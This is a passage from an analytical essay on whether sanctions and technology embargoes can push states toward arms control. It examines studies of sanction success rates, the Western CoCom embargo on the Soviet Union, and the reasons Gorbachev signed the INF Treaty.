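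Selection bias can also raise the observed success rate. Governments choose whom to threaten and how much to demand, and they probably make more threats where they expect to win. A high success rate against such targets would be a poor predictor of success against harder ones.

Morgan and colleagues leave standing threats out of their data. American law, for example, threatens sanctions against any country that explodes a nuclear device. Most countries comply because they never wanted to explode one, so including all such threats would greatly exaggerate how well threats work. But leaving them out also omits any government that wanted a bomb and dropped the idea for fear of sanctions.

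### Deterring states that depend on the United States

The American political scientist Nicholas Miller found that sanctions against nuclear proliferation work mainly by deterring states that depend on the United States from starting a weapons programme. The states that go ahead are mostly those with little to lose, so the sanctions that follow usually fail. The policy can therefore be effective even if most imposed sanctions fail, because the states it deters are never sanctioned.

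Two cases in Hufbauer's data involve dependent states that had already taken steps toward reprocessing nuclear fuel. South Korea, which relied on American military protection, cancelled its reprocessing plant under American and Canadian pressure. Pape considers the reasons unclear and credits sanctions only because there is no firm evidence for another cause. Taiwan, which also relied on American support, promised to stop reprocessing. Hufbauer and colleagues counted this as a success, but Pape counts it as a failure because Taiwan carried on. Dependence therefore seems to help, but it doesn't guarantee that a government will keep its word.

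Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded in 46% of cases where the two countries had been on cordial terms, 33% where relations were neutral and 19% where they were antagonistic. They suggest that friends have more trade, aid and goodwill to lose and, as Drezner also suggests, worry less about looking weak.

Miller's finding applies poorly to rivals. A rival has no American alliance to lose and often less American trade, and it has usually started its programme already, so the United States would have to compel it to stop instead of deterring it from starting. If anything, his argument predicts that sanctions on rivals will mostly fail. A rival might still depend on the United States for a particular input, and fear of losing that input might deter the rival from a step it has not yet taken. The restraint of American allies doesn't show this, so the claim would need evidence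 about the specific input and step.

### A great power and a central military technology

The 19% success rate for adversaries overstates how often sanctions work without military force. It represents nine successes in about 47 observations, and seven of the nine involved force or the threat of it. Four of those seven are from the Second World War, which is counted as two targets with two goals each. The other two successes make up about 4% of the observations.

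The success rate was zero when a coercer demanded a major policy change from an adversary and 40% when it wanted to impair an adversary's military potential. A demand to limit an important weapon could plausibly go under either heading. The 40% rate is much less relevant to such a demand, because that category includes the blockades of both world wars, and a campaign to weaken a rival can succeed without the rival agreeing to anything.

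Only one of Pape's five successes was against a great power, the Soviet Union, which released six prisoners of no military importance. The South Korean case is the closest to arms control, but South Korea was an ally and gave up a plant it had not yet bought.

Recent experience with Russia also suggests caution, because a large country with other big trading partners can evidently absorb a great deal of pressure. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) recall in *Economic Sanctions* that economists in 1990 tended to think sanctions would get Iraq out of Kuwait within a year. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, almost all scholars expected sanctions to do serious economic damage but not to bring about a withdrawal. Yalcin and colleagues estimate that the sanctions of 2022–2023 cut Russia's trade with the countries imposing them by about 24%, relative to its trade with countries that did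 not. They also find that trading with China, India and Turkey became cheaper for Russia, perhaps by enough to offset its losses.

Researchers disagree about whether heavier sanctions work better. Hufbauer and colleagues found the economic cost to the target to be one of the more reliable predictors of success. Pape found no significant relationship after he recoded the outcomes, but with only five clear successes, he was unlikely to detect one unless it was very strong. His stronger evidence is Iraq, which lost 48% of its national product for over five years without giving in. Under the strict TIES rule, sanctions by several countries succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 31% for those by a single country, though coalitions may also form more readily around demands that the target is likely to accept.

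This evidence justifies low expectations for sanctions meant to win a major military concession from a great power, especially without any threat of force. There are too few comparable cases to estimate a precise probability. Arms control isn't one of the nine objectives in the Global Sanctions Data Base, so such demands are classified under other headings, such as policy change and preventing war.

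The averages are also of little use for judging rewards and assurances. TIES coders looked for rewards that coercers offered or provided, but they recorded the answer as missing in about 97% of cases, because finding no evidence of an offer doesn't prove that nobody made one. Yalcin and colleagues observe that governments seldom lift sanctions once imposed, which might make a target doubt any promise of relief. In TIES, by contrast, three-quarters of the cases with a known end were over within 2.7 years, though many of these were only threats or trade disputes. A government deciding whether to give up a weapon would most want to know how often coercers kept their promises to targets that complied, and neither finding shows this.

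## Did the Western technology embargo move the Soviet Union towards arms control?

For 45 years the United States and its allies restricted what the Soviet Union could buy, and for much of that time they also negotiated with it over weapons. If withholding technology brings a great power to arms control, the effect should be visible in this case.

### How CoCom worked

CoCom, the committee that coordinated the embargo, began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. It had seven members at first, and by 1953 it included Japan and most of NATO. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), written for the US Congress, explains that CoCom was not based on a treaty and its members had no legal duty to follow its decisions. They may never have written their agreement down. West German officials thought that making CoCom a formal organisation would probably destroy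 it, because some members, notably France, would refuse to acknowledge it in public.

The embargo depended on American money in its early years. In 1949 Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in American aid, while its trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. A 1951 law threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold forbidden goods to the Soviet bloc, but the United States never carried out the threat.

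CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, nuclear items and industrial goods with possible military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Its members argued mostly about the industrial list. They embargoed some of these goods, limited the quantity of others, and allowed sales of the rest if the seller's government tracked how the buyer used them.

A CoCom government that wanted to sell an embargoed item had to ask for an exception, and every other member had to agree. CoCom refused only 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases, although it made nearly 40% of that year's requests, largely because American firms led the world in computers. The low refusal rate presumably understates how much trade the embargo stopped, because firms wouldn't have bothered to ask for exceptions they were sure not to get.

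The criteria for the industrial list are good evidence of the embargo's purpose. A panel of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, set them out in *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* (1987). Members could list an item if it was mainly for making or using weapons, if it contained unique know-how for making them, or if the Soviet bloc needed it for weapons and was unlikely to produce it soon. None of these criteria depended on Soviet conduct, so the Soviet Union could not get an item off the list by signing a treaty, although it could in principle do so by learning to make the item.

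Moscow could expect the embargo to continue whether or not it limited its weapons (in the bargaining model, *r* and *q* were both close to 1), so it had little reason to make concessions.

### Tighter and looser controls

In *CoCom and American Export Control Policy*, Mastanduno (1990) distinguishes two American strategies. From 1949 to 1969, and again in the early Reagan years, Washington favoured economic warfare, with broad restrictions meant to slow the growth of the whole Soviet economy. At other times it preferred linkage, which tied trade to Soviet conduct. Its allies generally disliked both strategies.

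CoCom kept its industrial list secret, but researchers estimated its length from the lists that member governments published and from interviews. The list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 170 by August 1954 and 118 by July 1958. It had 161 items in 1965 and 149 in 1976. These counts are only a rough guide to how strict the embargo was, because a single entry could cover a whole class of goods.

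In the 1970s the members eased the embargo mostly through exceptions, whose value rose from $19 million in 1969 to $214 million in 1977 (unadjusted for inflation). They also let Western companies build whole factories in the Soviet Union. Wallerstein and Snyder note that one of these, on the Kama River, made trucks that the Soviet army used when it invaded Afghanistan.

After that invasion, CoCom stopped granting exceptions for the Soviet Union. The Reagan administration then persuaded the allies to hold CoCom's first ministerial meeting in 25 years, in January 1982. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, members later restricted more machine tools, robotics, software and semiconductor manufacturing equipment, but lifted controls on simpler computers. They cut the control lists in 1990 and 1991, after communist governments had fallen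 across Eastern Europe, and dissolved CoCom in 1994.

### Using trade to change Soviet conduct

President Nixon came closest to using trade to help arms control. He blocked several attempts by the Commerce Department to shorten the list of controlled goods, because he wanted better Soviet behaviour on other issues first. In May 1972 the two governments signed the SALT I agreements on missiles and missile defences, and in October they signed a trade agreement that promised to lower American tariffs on Soviet goods to the normal rate.

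The prospect of trade may have helped move the Soviet Union towards arms control, but it was at most an extra inducement, because in SALT I each side accepted limits on its own weapons in return for limits on the other's. Lower tariffs would also have left CoCom's embargo in place.

Congress then passed the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which made the lower tariffs depend on whether communist countries let their citizens emigrate. Its supporters were concerned mainly with Soviet Jews. In January 1975 Moscow rejected the trade agreement on these terms.

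The Soviet Union had agreed terms with the president, and Congress then demanded more. Pauly describes this problem with partners, although here it undermined a reward rather than the lifting of a penalty. The demand was also public and concerned how the Soviet government treated its own citizens, which probably made it harder to accept. Yet the arms talks continued without the trade agreement, and the two governments signed SALT II in 1979, so Soviet interest in limiting missiles evidently didn't depend on lower tariffs.

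The next attempts went no better. President Carter restricted grain sales to punish the Soviet Union for invading Afghanistan, but Reagan, under political pressure at home, soon lifted the restrictions while Soviet troops were still there. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, Reagan banned American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that made such equipment under American licence.

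This caused a dispute between the United States and its allies. Britain and France used laws that forbade companies on their territory to obey the American order. Reagan withdrew the order on 13 November 1982, and the allies agreed to a thorough review of East–West trade. The United States therefore lifted the sanctions in return for a concession from Western Europe, not from Moscow.

None of these demands, over emigration, Afghanistan or Poland, was about limiting weapons. Washington never offered the Soviet Union technology in exchange for arms limits, so these cases can't show that it would have refused. They do show that such an offer would have been hard to make credible. Congress could change the terms, and the allies, whose agreement CoCom needed, thought its controls should serve only military security. The National Academies' panel agreed with the allies and warned that using CoCom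 to punish Soviet behaviour could endanger the embargo.

### How far behind did the embargo keep the Soviet Union?

In 1987 the same panel judged that the Soviet Union was on average about five to ten years behind the West in most technology with both civilian and military uses, and wasn't catching up. A 1986 CIA report, which Merton cites in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, put the gap in semiconductors at eight to nine years.

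These estimates cover the whole gap and don't isolate the embargo's effect. The CIA thought export controls were only "possibly" a factor and blamed Soviet production and management more. The gap was also smaller in weapons than in the economy as a whole. According to the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, Soviet weapons in service were often as modern as Western ones, although the West kept its lead in the most advanced systems. Moscow assigned its best people and equipment to weapons first, so a shortage of computers would have hurt civilian industry first.

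The Soviet Union also got a great deal past the controls. In 1981 a KGB officer code-named Farewell gave French intelligence documents on how Moscow acquired Western technology. They indicated that in 1976–1980 the Soviet Union had met more than 3,500 requests from its industrial ministries for particular equipment or documents, about half of all such requests. Some 70% of what it obtained was subject to Western controls. (The officials who wrote these papers were reporting to their superiors and may have exaggerated.)

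Spies accounted for the most important losses, and export controls could do little to stop them. Smugglers supplied much of the rest. Richard Mueller, a West German, reportedly had more than 75 companies at one point. In 1983 his firms bought seven large American VAX computers, which were useful for designing microchips, and tried to send them to the Soviet Union through South Africa and West Germany. Swedish and West German authorities seized most of the shipment, but some got through. Tighter controls in the 1980s didn't stop the smuggling, which the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) found had continued through 1990.

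The Soviet Union found it easier to get Western technology than to use it. Merton describes a 1975 survey, taken years after Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers. Many of the machines stood idle, and 85% of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand with tracing paper. Copying an advanced chip was harder still, because a factory needs the right processes and materials as well as a sample. The National Academies' panel therefore thought it did little military harm if the Soviet Union obtained a few units of most products. Machines that make other machines were an exception, since even a few could improve a whole production line.

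### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

One such exception became public in 1987. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg had broken CoCom's rules by supplying the Soviet Union with computer-controlled milling machines worth about $17 million. The machines could shape quieter submarine propellers, which would make Soviet submarines harder to track.

Members of Congress smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. In 1988 Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg from exporting to the United States for three years. It also barred both companies, and Toshiba Machine's parent company, Toshiba, from American government contracts for the same period. Estimates of the damage varied widely. Marks, in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, puts the cost of new ways to track the submarines at up to $8 billion. Merton mentions $30 billion,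 a figure based mainly on an exaggerated claim that the United States would have to replace its whole fleet of nuclear submarines.

The affair is good evidence that controls on particular machines could matter, and that a single leak could undo them. It also suggests that the embargo was largely separate from arms control. In 1987 Washington was angrily defending the embargo while finishing the INF Treaty, and it didn't offer to relax the embargo to get the treaty.

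### Controls and treaties side by side

| Period | Controls on the Soviet Union | Major arms control agreements signed |
|---|---|---|
| 1949–1953 | Tightening; the list more than triples | None |
| 1954–1968 | Looser after large cuts in 1954 and 1958 | Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963), Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) |
| 1969–1979 | Looser still; many more exceptions | SALT I, including the treaty on missile defences (1972); SALT II (1979, never ratified) |
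| 1980–1985 | Tightening; no exceptions | None |
| 1986–1988 | Still tight | INF Treaty (1987) |
| 1989–1991 | Loosening | Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990), START (1991) |

Most of the agreements came when controls were loose or loosening, and none came during the two periods of tightening. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a tight embargo led Moscow to sign.

Loosening the embargo did not necessarily produce the treaties either. Better relations made governments more willing both to trade and to limit weapons, while crises such as the Korean War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made them less willing to do either. Western European governments also pressed for shorter lists of embargoed goods because they wanted to sell more.

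The INF Treaty is the only agreement on the list that could support the case for the embargo, since the Soviet Union signed it after seven years of tight controls. But the controls were already tight when the missile talks broke down in 1983, so they could explain the treaty only if their effects built up after that.

### Did falling behind change Soviet minds?

Technology embargoes work slowly, so comparing the dates of the embargo and of arms control agreements may miss its effect. The embargo could have led to arms control without anyone offering to lift it, by helping to convince Soviet leaders that they would lose an arms race that depended on computers and electronics. A government that expects to fall further behind has reason to prefer agreeing to limits early over continuing to compete.

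This argument has some merit. The Soviet Union was far behind the West in the very technologies that advanced weapons needed, and it clearly cared about the gap. It employed tens of thousands of people to acquire foreign technology, and it lobbied hard to break up the Western embargo, which Merton considers perhaps the strongest indirect evidence that the controls worked.

Cappiello's *Minding the Gap* (2010) suggests how even partial controls could have done lasting damage. In 1967 the Soviet government decided to rely on importing and copying Western computers. Soviet researchers had to abandon much of their own work, and the country came to depend on machines that its rivals could withhold. Cappiello argues that Western controls and Soviet policy together widened the computing gap far more than either side expected, and hastened the collapse of communism.

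But the Soviet Union itself made the 1967 decision, within months of the United States agreeing to license production lines for some simple computers to Eastern Europe. Western sales helped to make copying attractive, so a complete embargo might have left the Soviet computer industry more independent. The idle photocopiers also suggest that the Soviet Union would have fallen behind even with freer access to Western goods. If a sense of falling behind did move Soviet leaders towards arms control, the embargo contributed only through the part of the gap that it caused, and nobody has measured that part convincingly.

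Falling behind in technology could also lead the Soviet Union away from arms control. Through the 1970s and early 1980s, Moscow responded by stealing more technology and building more weapons. The gap may have made arms limits more attractive to leaders who were already looking for a way out of the arms race, and the embargo may have widened the gap somewhat. A stronger claim would need records showing that Soviet leaders blamed the embargo for their position and gave that as a reason to accept limits.

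## Why did Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty?

The West never offered to lift its technology embargo in return for arms limits, but it did offer to give up the American missiles that reached Western Europe in 1983. The Soviet Union accepted in 1987. The INF Treaty is therefore better evidence than the embargo that pressure can bring a great power to arms control, although much else changed between 1983 and 1987.

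### From the SS-20 to the walkout

In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads, to replace older single-warhead missiles. It could reach Western Europe and parts of Asia but not the American mainland. Soviet leaders don't seem to have thought much about how the West would react. Vitaly Kataev, a senior official in the Communist Party's defence industry department, later said that the defence minister and a few party secretaries had made the decision alone, under pressure from missile designers and factories. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* cites the case to show how much power the arms industry had.

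West European governments feared that the United States would not answer an SS-20 attack on them with its own long-range missiles, because that would invite an attack on American cities. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe unless talks with the Soviet Union succeeded first. This became known as the dual-track decision. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker argue in *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It* that NATO was at least as concerned with its own credibility as with the Soviet threat. The British government wanted the new missiles for their own sake and accepted arms control in order to get them.

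The Pershing II missile worried Moscow most. The Soviet Union claimed that the missile could hit its targets five to eight minutes after launch, while NATO's experts calculated 15 to 20 minutes. Soviet leaders feared that it could kill them before they had time to respond.

On 18 November 1981 President Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s and the older missiles they were replacing. Moscow would have had to scrap missiles it already had to stop a NATO deployment that had not yet begun and that public protest might still prevent. It refused, and when the American missiles began to arrive in November 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks.

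### From the return to talks to the treaty

A year later the two governments agreed to resume negotiations in 1985, with parallel talks on intermediate-range missiles, strategic weapons and weapons in space. Gorbachev came to power that March. In January 1986 he proposed to abolish all nuclear weapons in three stages, the first of which would remove American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles from Europe.

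Gorbachev met Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986. He accepted the zero option for Europe, agreed to reduce or even eliminate the missiles in Soviet Asia, and dropped the demand that British and French nuclear weapons count towards the Western total. But he offered these concessions as part of a package that also limited the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for ballistic missile defences, some of them in space. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without a deal. Reagan later complained in *National Security Decision Directive 260* that linking the missiles to SDI was a major step backward, because he and Gorbachev had agreed in 1985 to work towards a separate interim agreement on intermediate-range missiles.

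Gorbachev gave up the link four months later. On 25 February 1987, his adviser Alexander Yakovlev wrote to him that if he wanted a treaty on strategic weapons while Reagan was still president, he had to sign a separate INF agreement as soon as possible. The next day, Gorbachev told the Politburo, the party's highest decision-making body, that the talks were reaching a dead end. Andrei Gromyko, a former longtime foreign minister and no reformer, suggested taking the SS-20s out of the package, according to the Politburo's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987), which records both remarks. Gorbachev announced the change on 28 February. A history of the talks in the CIA's files lists an American draft treaty four days later.

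In April he made another large concession. The Americans wanted the treaty to cover the Oka, a new Soviet missile that its makers had tested only to 400 kilometres, although the treaty was to start at 500. Secretary of State George Shultz warned that the United States would otherwise have to deploy similar missiles in Europe. Gorbachev agreed at a meeting to which he had not invited Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, who opposed the idea. The defence minister called the decision a "state crime". A few weeks later a West German teenager flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed near Red Square, which gave Gorbachev an excuse to replace him. (The generals' case was weaker than it looked. A Soviet document from that October put the range of a modified Oka at up to 600 kilometres and recommended not telling the Americans.)

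Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. It required both countries to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres within three years. According to *Milestones*, a history series from the US State Department, no earlier treaty had required the destruction of existing weapons. The totals were very unequal:

| Missiles destroyed | Soviet Union | United States |
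|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range (above 1,000 km) | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter-range (500–1,000 km) | 957 | 169 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

The Soviet Union's cuts were even larger when measured in warheads, since 654 of its missiles were multiple-warhead SS-20s. But the treaty covered only about 3–4% of the two countries' nuclear arsenals. It left out missiles launched from ships and aircraft, and it let both sides keep the warheads from the missiles they destroyed.

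### What the American missiles contributed

While preparing for Reykjavik, Gorbachev told colleagues the Pershing IIs were "a gun pressed to our temple". He used a similar image in his memoirs, but the earlier remark is better evidence because he made it in private, before there was a treaty to defend. Savranskaya and Blanton also find that the Soviet military supported the treaty, despite its objections over the Oka, because it removed the American missiles with the shortest flight times.

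This pressure was easier to trade away than most sanctions because it came from particular missiles, which the treaty required the United States to destroy while Soviet inspectors watched. In the bargaining model's terms, the chance that the pressure would continue after compliance (*q*) was low, and Moscow did not have to take this on trust. A later president could have built new missiles, but only after years of work and in open breach of the treaty. By contrast, a government can often reimpose a lifted sanction quickly.

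The two sides probably could not have agreed on zero in this form if the United States had had no missiles in Europe to give up. Reagan's 1981 offer was close to a deal on those terms, and the Soviet Union turned it down. Without the Pershings, the United States could have offered at most a promise to keep its missiles out of Europe, and the Soviet military would have had much less reason to accept the loss of its SS-20s. Gorbachev might have scrapped some SS-20s anyway to improve relations with Western Europe, but that unilateral cut would have put no limits on the United States.

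But the missiles alone were not enough. They began arriving in November 1983, and Moscow's terms hardly changed for the next two years. The uneven totals are also hard to explain as a simple exchange of one threat for another. Shultz's warning about new American missiles may have helped him get the Oka included in the treaty, but Gorbachev had to override his own generals to agree to it.

### The arms build-up and Star Wars

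Some writers give much more of the credit to American strength in general. In *Victory* (1994), Peter Schweizer describes a Reagan administration strategy to hasten the Soviet collapse. William Inboden, in *The Peacemaker* (2022), also credits Reagan's pressure but gives diplomacy a larger role. He argues that Reagan wanted to push the Soviet system until it produced a reforming leader, and then negotiate with him.

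Reagan intended his build-up to bring the Soviet Union to the negotiating table, but it is less clear whether it had that effect. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington for more than two decades, wrote that it "backfired" and made Moscow dig in for a long confrontation. As a Soviet official, he had reason to say so, but the record up to 1985 mostly supports him.

SDI, which Reagan announced in March 1983, is the part of the build-up that people most often credit and the part with the best Soviet evidence. The usual claim is that Soviet leaders saw they could not afford to match it and so had to make concessions. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig tested this claim against documents and notes that Kataev kept from his years in the party's defence apparatus.

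He found that the Soviet military and defence industry did not specifically assess SDI's potential effect until about 1985, after Moscow had already agreed to return to the talks, so fear of SDI can't explain the return. Moscow had insisted on discussing space weapons, but it had been trying to ban them since before Reagan's speech, and the United States gave way and put them on the agenda.

In July 1985, four months after Gorbachev took power, the Soviet government approved two large programmes of missile defence and space weapons. The defence industry had filled them largely with projects already under way, and most of these never got beyond paper. Contrary to the usual story of a ruinous race, Podvig concludes that the response to SDI probably put no measurable strain on the economy, although military spending as a whole certainly did.

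One of these projects, Skif, shows how priorities changed. It was to be a laser weapon in orbit, and in 1985 the government ordered its designers to launch a mock-up as soon as possible. After Reykjavik, the planned experiments embarrassed a government that was trying to keep weapons out of space, and officials cancelled the most weapon-like ones in February 1987. The spacecraft was launched without them that May. A software error kept it from reaching orbit, which probably spared Moscow a diplomatic problem.

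Meanwhile, Soviet planners were finding cheaper ways to counter SDI. Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat an American defence, and by July 1987 it had plans for decoys, faster-burning rockets and anti-satellite weapons. Most of these used proven technology. Podvig thinks the plans made Soviet leaders confident enough to go ahead with arms reductions. They can't be the whole reason for the INF concession, because Gorbachev had stopped tying a deal on the missiles to SDI five months before the plans were ready. But he had been telling colleagues to "stop being afraid of SDI" since March 1986.

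At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered deep cuts in strategic weapons on the condition that SDI be limited. A defender of the SDI explanation could cite this offer, but Podvig argues that Moscow wanted the cuts anyway and saw SDI as an obstacle to them. The INF Treaty supports his argument, since the Soviet Union gave up its intermediate-range missiles without getting any limits on SDI. If anything, SDI delayed the treaty for at least four months after Reykjavik, because a deal on the missiles was tied to the SDI dispute and neither leader would give way.

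These findings rest heavily on one official's papers, and the General Staff's archives remain closed. They are also less informative about the rest of the American build-up, such as new strategic missiles and bombers. Still, nobody has produced comparable evidence from inside the Soviet government that the wider build-up led it to accept the INF terms.

### Economic decline and the cost of isolation

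Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that historians have underrated economic pressure on the Soviet Union. Soviet economic growth had been slowing since 1960, and the rate fell by half between 1975 and 1980. In the decade before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. Britain fell behind Germany at a slightly slower rate before the First World War, and its leaders were alarmed enough to rethink their foreign policy. The Soviet Union was in a worse position than Britain because its economy had never been larger than 57% of the American one, even by the CIA's estimate, which was probably too generous.

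Economic isolation added to the Soviet Union's costs. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that the globalisation of production influenced Soviet policy much more than earlier scholars had recognised. Western firms increasingly spread their production and research across borders, and the Soviet bloc was largely shut out. CoCom's controls contributed to this isolation, but so did the Soviet Union's own economic system and its hostility to the West.

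This explanation fits what Gorbachev and people around him were saying. A few months before he took power, Gorbachev warned that the country could enter the next millennium as a great power only if its economy grew faster. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary in January 1986 that reviving the country required freeing it from the burden of the arms race. One objection is that the economy was already struggling under Andropov, but each further year of stagnation made it harder to believe that the trouble would pass.

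But Brooks and Wohlforth address a much broader question, which is why the Soviet Union pulled back from the Cold War in general. The INF Treaty can't have saved much money. It covered a small part of the arsenal, the Soviet Union had already built the missiles, and the Oka was expensive to destroy. Podvig finds that Soviet internal discussions did not focus much on moving resources from military to civilian industry until about 1988. The economy gave Gorbachev a reason to end the arms race, and the treaty was a step towards that, but the economy doesn't explain why he accepted such unequal terms or dropped his demand for limits on SDI.

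### New ideas about security

Other scholars point to changes in how Soviet leaders saw the world. Robert English, in *Russia and the Idea of the West* (2000), traces these changes to reform-minded intellectuals who wanted their country to join the West. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) emphasises contacts between Soviet and Western scientists and disarmament campaigners.

The physicist Evgeny Velikhov and his colleagues studied SDI, the US missile defence programme, in close cooperation with American scientists. Savranskaya and Blanton credit Velikhov and fellow scientist Roald Sagdeev with helping to persuade Gorbachev that SDI wouldn't work, which made it easier for him to stop tying an INF agreement to limits on the programme. But Velikhov also chaired a commission for the Soviet defence industry, and it concluded that even prototypes of laser and similar weapons were unlikely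 before about 2000. Gorbachev might therefore have heard the same advice without the scientists' foreign contacts.

Some of the new thinking came from the military. Akhromeyev and his staff, not the reformers around Gorbachev, drafted the January 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons. The General Staff had begun to doubt its own war plans long before. Soviet doctrine called for armies to advance 150 kilometres a day, but studies in 1968 and 1972 found that on a nuclear battlefield they could not advance even 50, and most of the soldiers would die of radiation. The planners could not say this openly because Party doctrine required victory.

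Akhromeyev also had a more traditional motive. Ridding Europe of nuclear weapons would remove the Pershing II and preserve the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. He and his colleagues reportedly expected the Americans to refuse. Gorbachev took the plan seriously and used it to commit his generals to deeper cuts than they had intended.

New ideas therefore seem to explain the size of Gorbachev's concessions better than his wish for a deal. An old-fashioned Soviet marshal could see the point of trading SS-20s for Pershings. But the defence ministry had accepted zero at Reykjavik only as part of the package with SDI, and it fought the inclusion of the Oka until a week before the signing.

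### Reagan's reassurance

On 16 January 1984, two months after the walkout, Reagan gave a speech that stressed the two countries' common interest in avoiding war. Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that he had turned from confrontation to reassurance before Gorbachev came to power. She has since qualified this and, as Gassert and colleagues report, now presents Reagan's military build-up and his wish to abolish nuclear weapons as parts of one consistent policy.

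In *The Triumph of Improvisation* (2014), James Graham Wilson doubts that either side followed a grand plan and gives more credit to leaders who adapted to one another. In *Engaging the Evil Empire* (2020), Simon Miles shows that the two governments were talking privately well before Gorbachev took power, while they denounced each other in public.

The reassurances, a warmer tone and the American concession over space weapons, may have made it easier for Moscow to return to the talks, but they didn't change what it would sign. Moscow took ten months after Reagan's speech to agree to return, and Podvig finds that Moscow made no significant change to its 1983 negotiating positions.

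The meetings between Reagan and Gorbachev are more likely to have done that. Savranskaya and Blanton write that Gorbachev left Geneva in 1985 believing that Reagan really wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and was more than a spokesman for the arms industry. They think this growing trust may have done even more than the scientists' advice to ease his fear of SDI. In a book summarised by the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, they also argue that the summits dramatically reduced both sides' sense of threat.

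Gorbachev's trust in Reagan is hard to separate from his interests, however. He wanted a deal and so had reason to think well of the man who could give him one. In his memo, Yakovlev wanted to move quickly because Reagan would soon leave office and the Republican right was strong. This suggests that Gorbachev's confidence in Reagan did not extend to whoever came next. Reagan was in a hurry too. The Iran–Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran and illegal funding of rebels in Nicaragua, had badly damaged him, and he needed a success.

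Gorbachev still worried that each concession would lead to another demand. In April 1987 he repeatedly accused Shultz of pushing him for more and failing to treat the Soviet Union as a great power. "I'm weeping for you," Shultz replied. Gorbachev gave up the Oka missile at the same meeting.

Moscow also tried to reassure the West. In late March 1987 the Soviet Union offered inspections at any time and place, which was more than the Americans were willing to accept. The National Security Archive (2019) finds that most of the boldest proposals for intrusive inspection in 1987 came from the Soviet side. These offers mattered because the United States, too, had to believe that a country with a long record of secrecy would destroy its missiles. On 30 March Margaret Thatcher told Gorbachev that Soviet forces frightened Western Europeans, who remembered the invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia,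 and he repeatedly brought this up in the Politburo afterwards.

### Why 1987 and not 1983?

Much of the pressure that was present when Gorbachev signed was also present when Andropov's negotiators walked out:

| | November 1983 | December 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| American missiles in Europe | First ones arriving | Established, with many more in place |
| SDI | Announced eight months earlier | Under way, but less frightening to Moscow |
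| Technology embargo | Tight | Tight |
| Soviet economy | Slow growth since the mid-1970s | Four more years of slow growth |
| Soviet leader | Andropov, gravely ill | Gorbachev |
| Summits during Reagan's presidency | None | Geneva, Reykjavik and Washington |

The embargo is the weakest explanation in this comparison, because it was tight in both years. At most, it contributed to the treaty indirectly by adding a little to Soviet economic decline.

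The deployed missiles are a better explanation, because they put more pressure on Moscow in 1987 than they had earlier. In 1981 and even in 1983, Soviet leaders could hope that West European protest would stop the deployments or cut them short. By 1987 they had seen several governments go through with them, as the resolve condition requires. But Soviet policy changed more than two years after the first missiles arrived and less than a year after Gorbachev took office, which suggests that Western resolve mattered only once a Soviet leader was prepared to respond to it.

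Andropov was dying, which complicates the claim that he refused the bargain Gorbachev accepted. His successor, Konstantin Chernenko, was hardly healthier, and Savranskaya and Blanton blame this incapacity for much of the paranoia and inertia of those years. A healthy conservative might have returned to the talks and perhaps offered to trade SS-20s for Pershings, as Akhromeyev was willing to do. But he would probably have kept the link to SDI for longer, and Reagan would have kept refusing it. That is uncertain, because Gromyko's suggestion in February 1987 shows that even an old opponent of concessions could see that the link was getting in the way.

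The most plausible account is that Washington could offer to remove US missiles in Europe that Moscow badly wanted gone, and that economic decline made Soviet leaders more eager to end the arms race. Gorbachev then accepted terms that his predecessors had refused and his generals disliked, partly because he had come to fear the United States less. A treaty of this kind probably would not have happened without the missiles, and another Soviet leader probably would not have signed one by 1987.

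### How the treaty ended

The United States first complained publicly about Russia's new missile in 2014. In February 2019 the Trump administration gave Russia six months to return to full compliance. Russia didn't, and the treaty expired on 2 August.

The ultimatum was a small attempt at compellence, but Russia may not have minded losing the treaty much. Gassert and colleagues note that both countries felt the treaty limited their response to Chinese and North Korean missiles. The threat that had worried Gorbachev was also gone, because the United States had destroyed its last Pershing II by 1991.

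## Did sanctions bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear deal?

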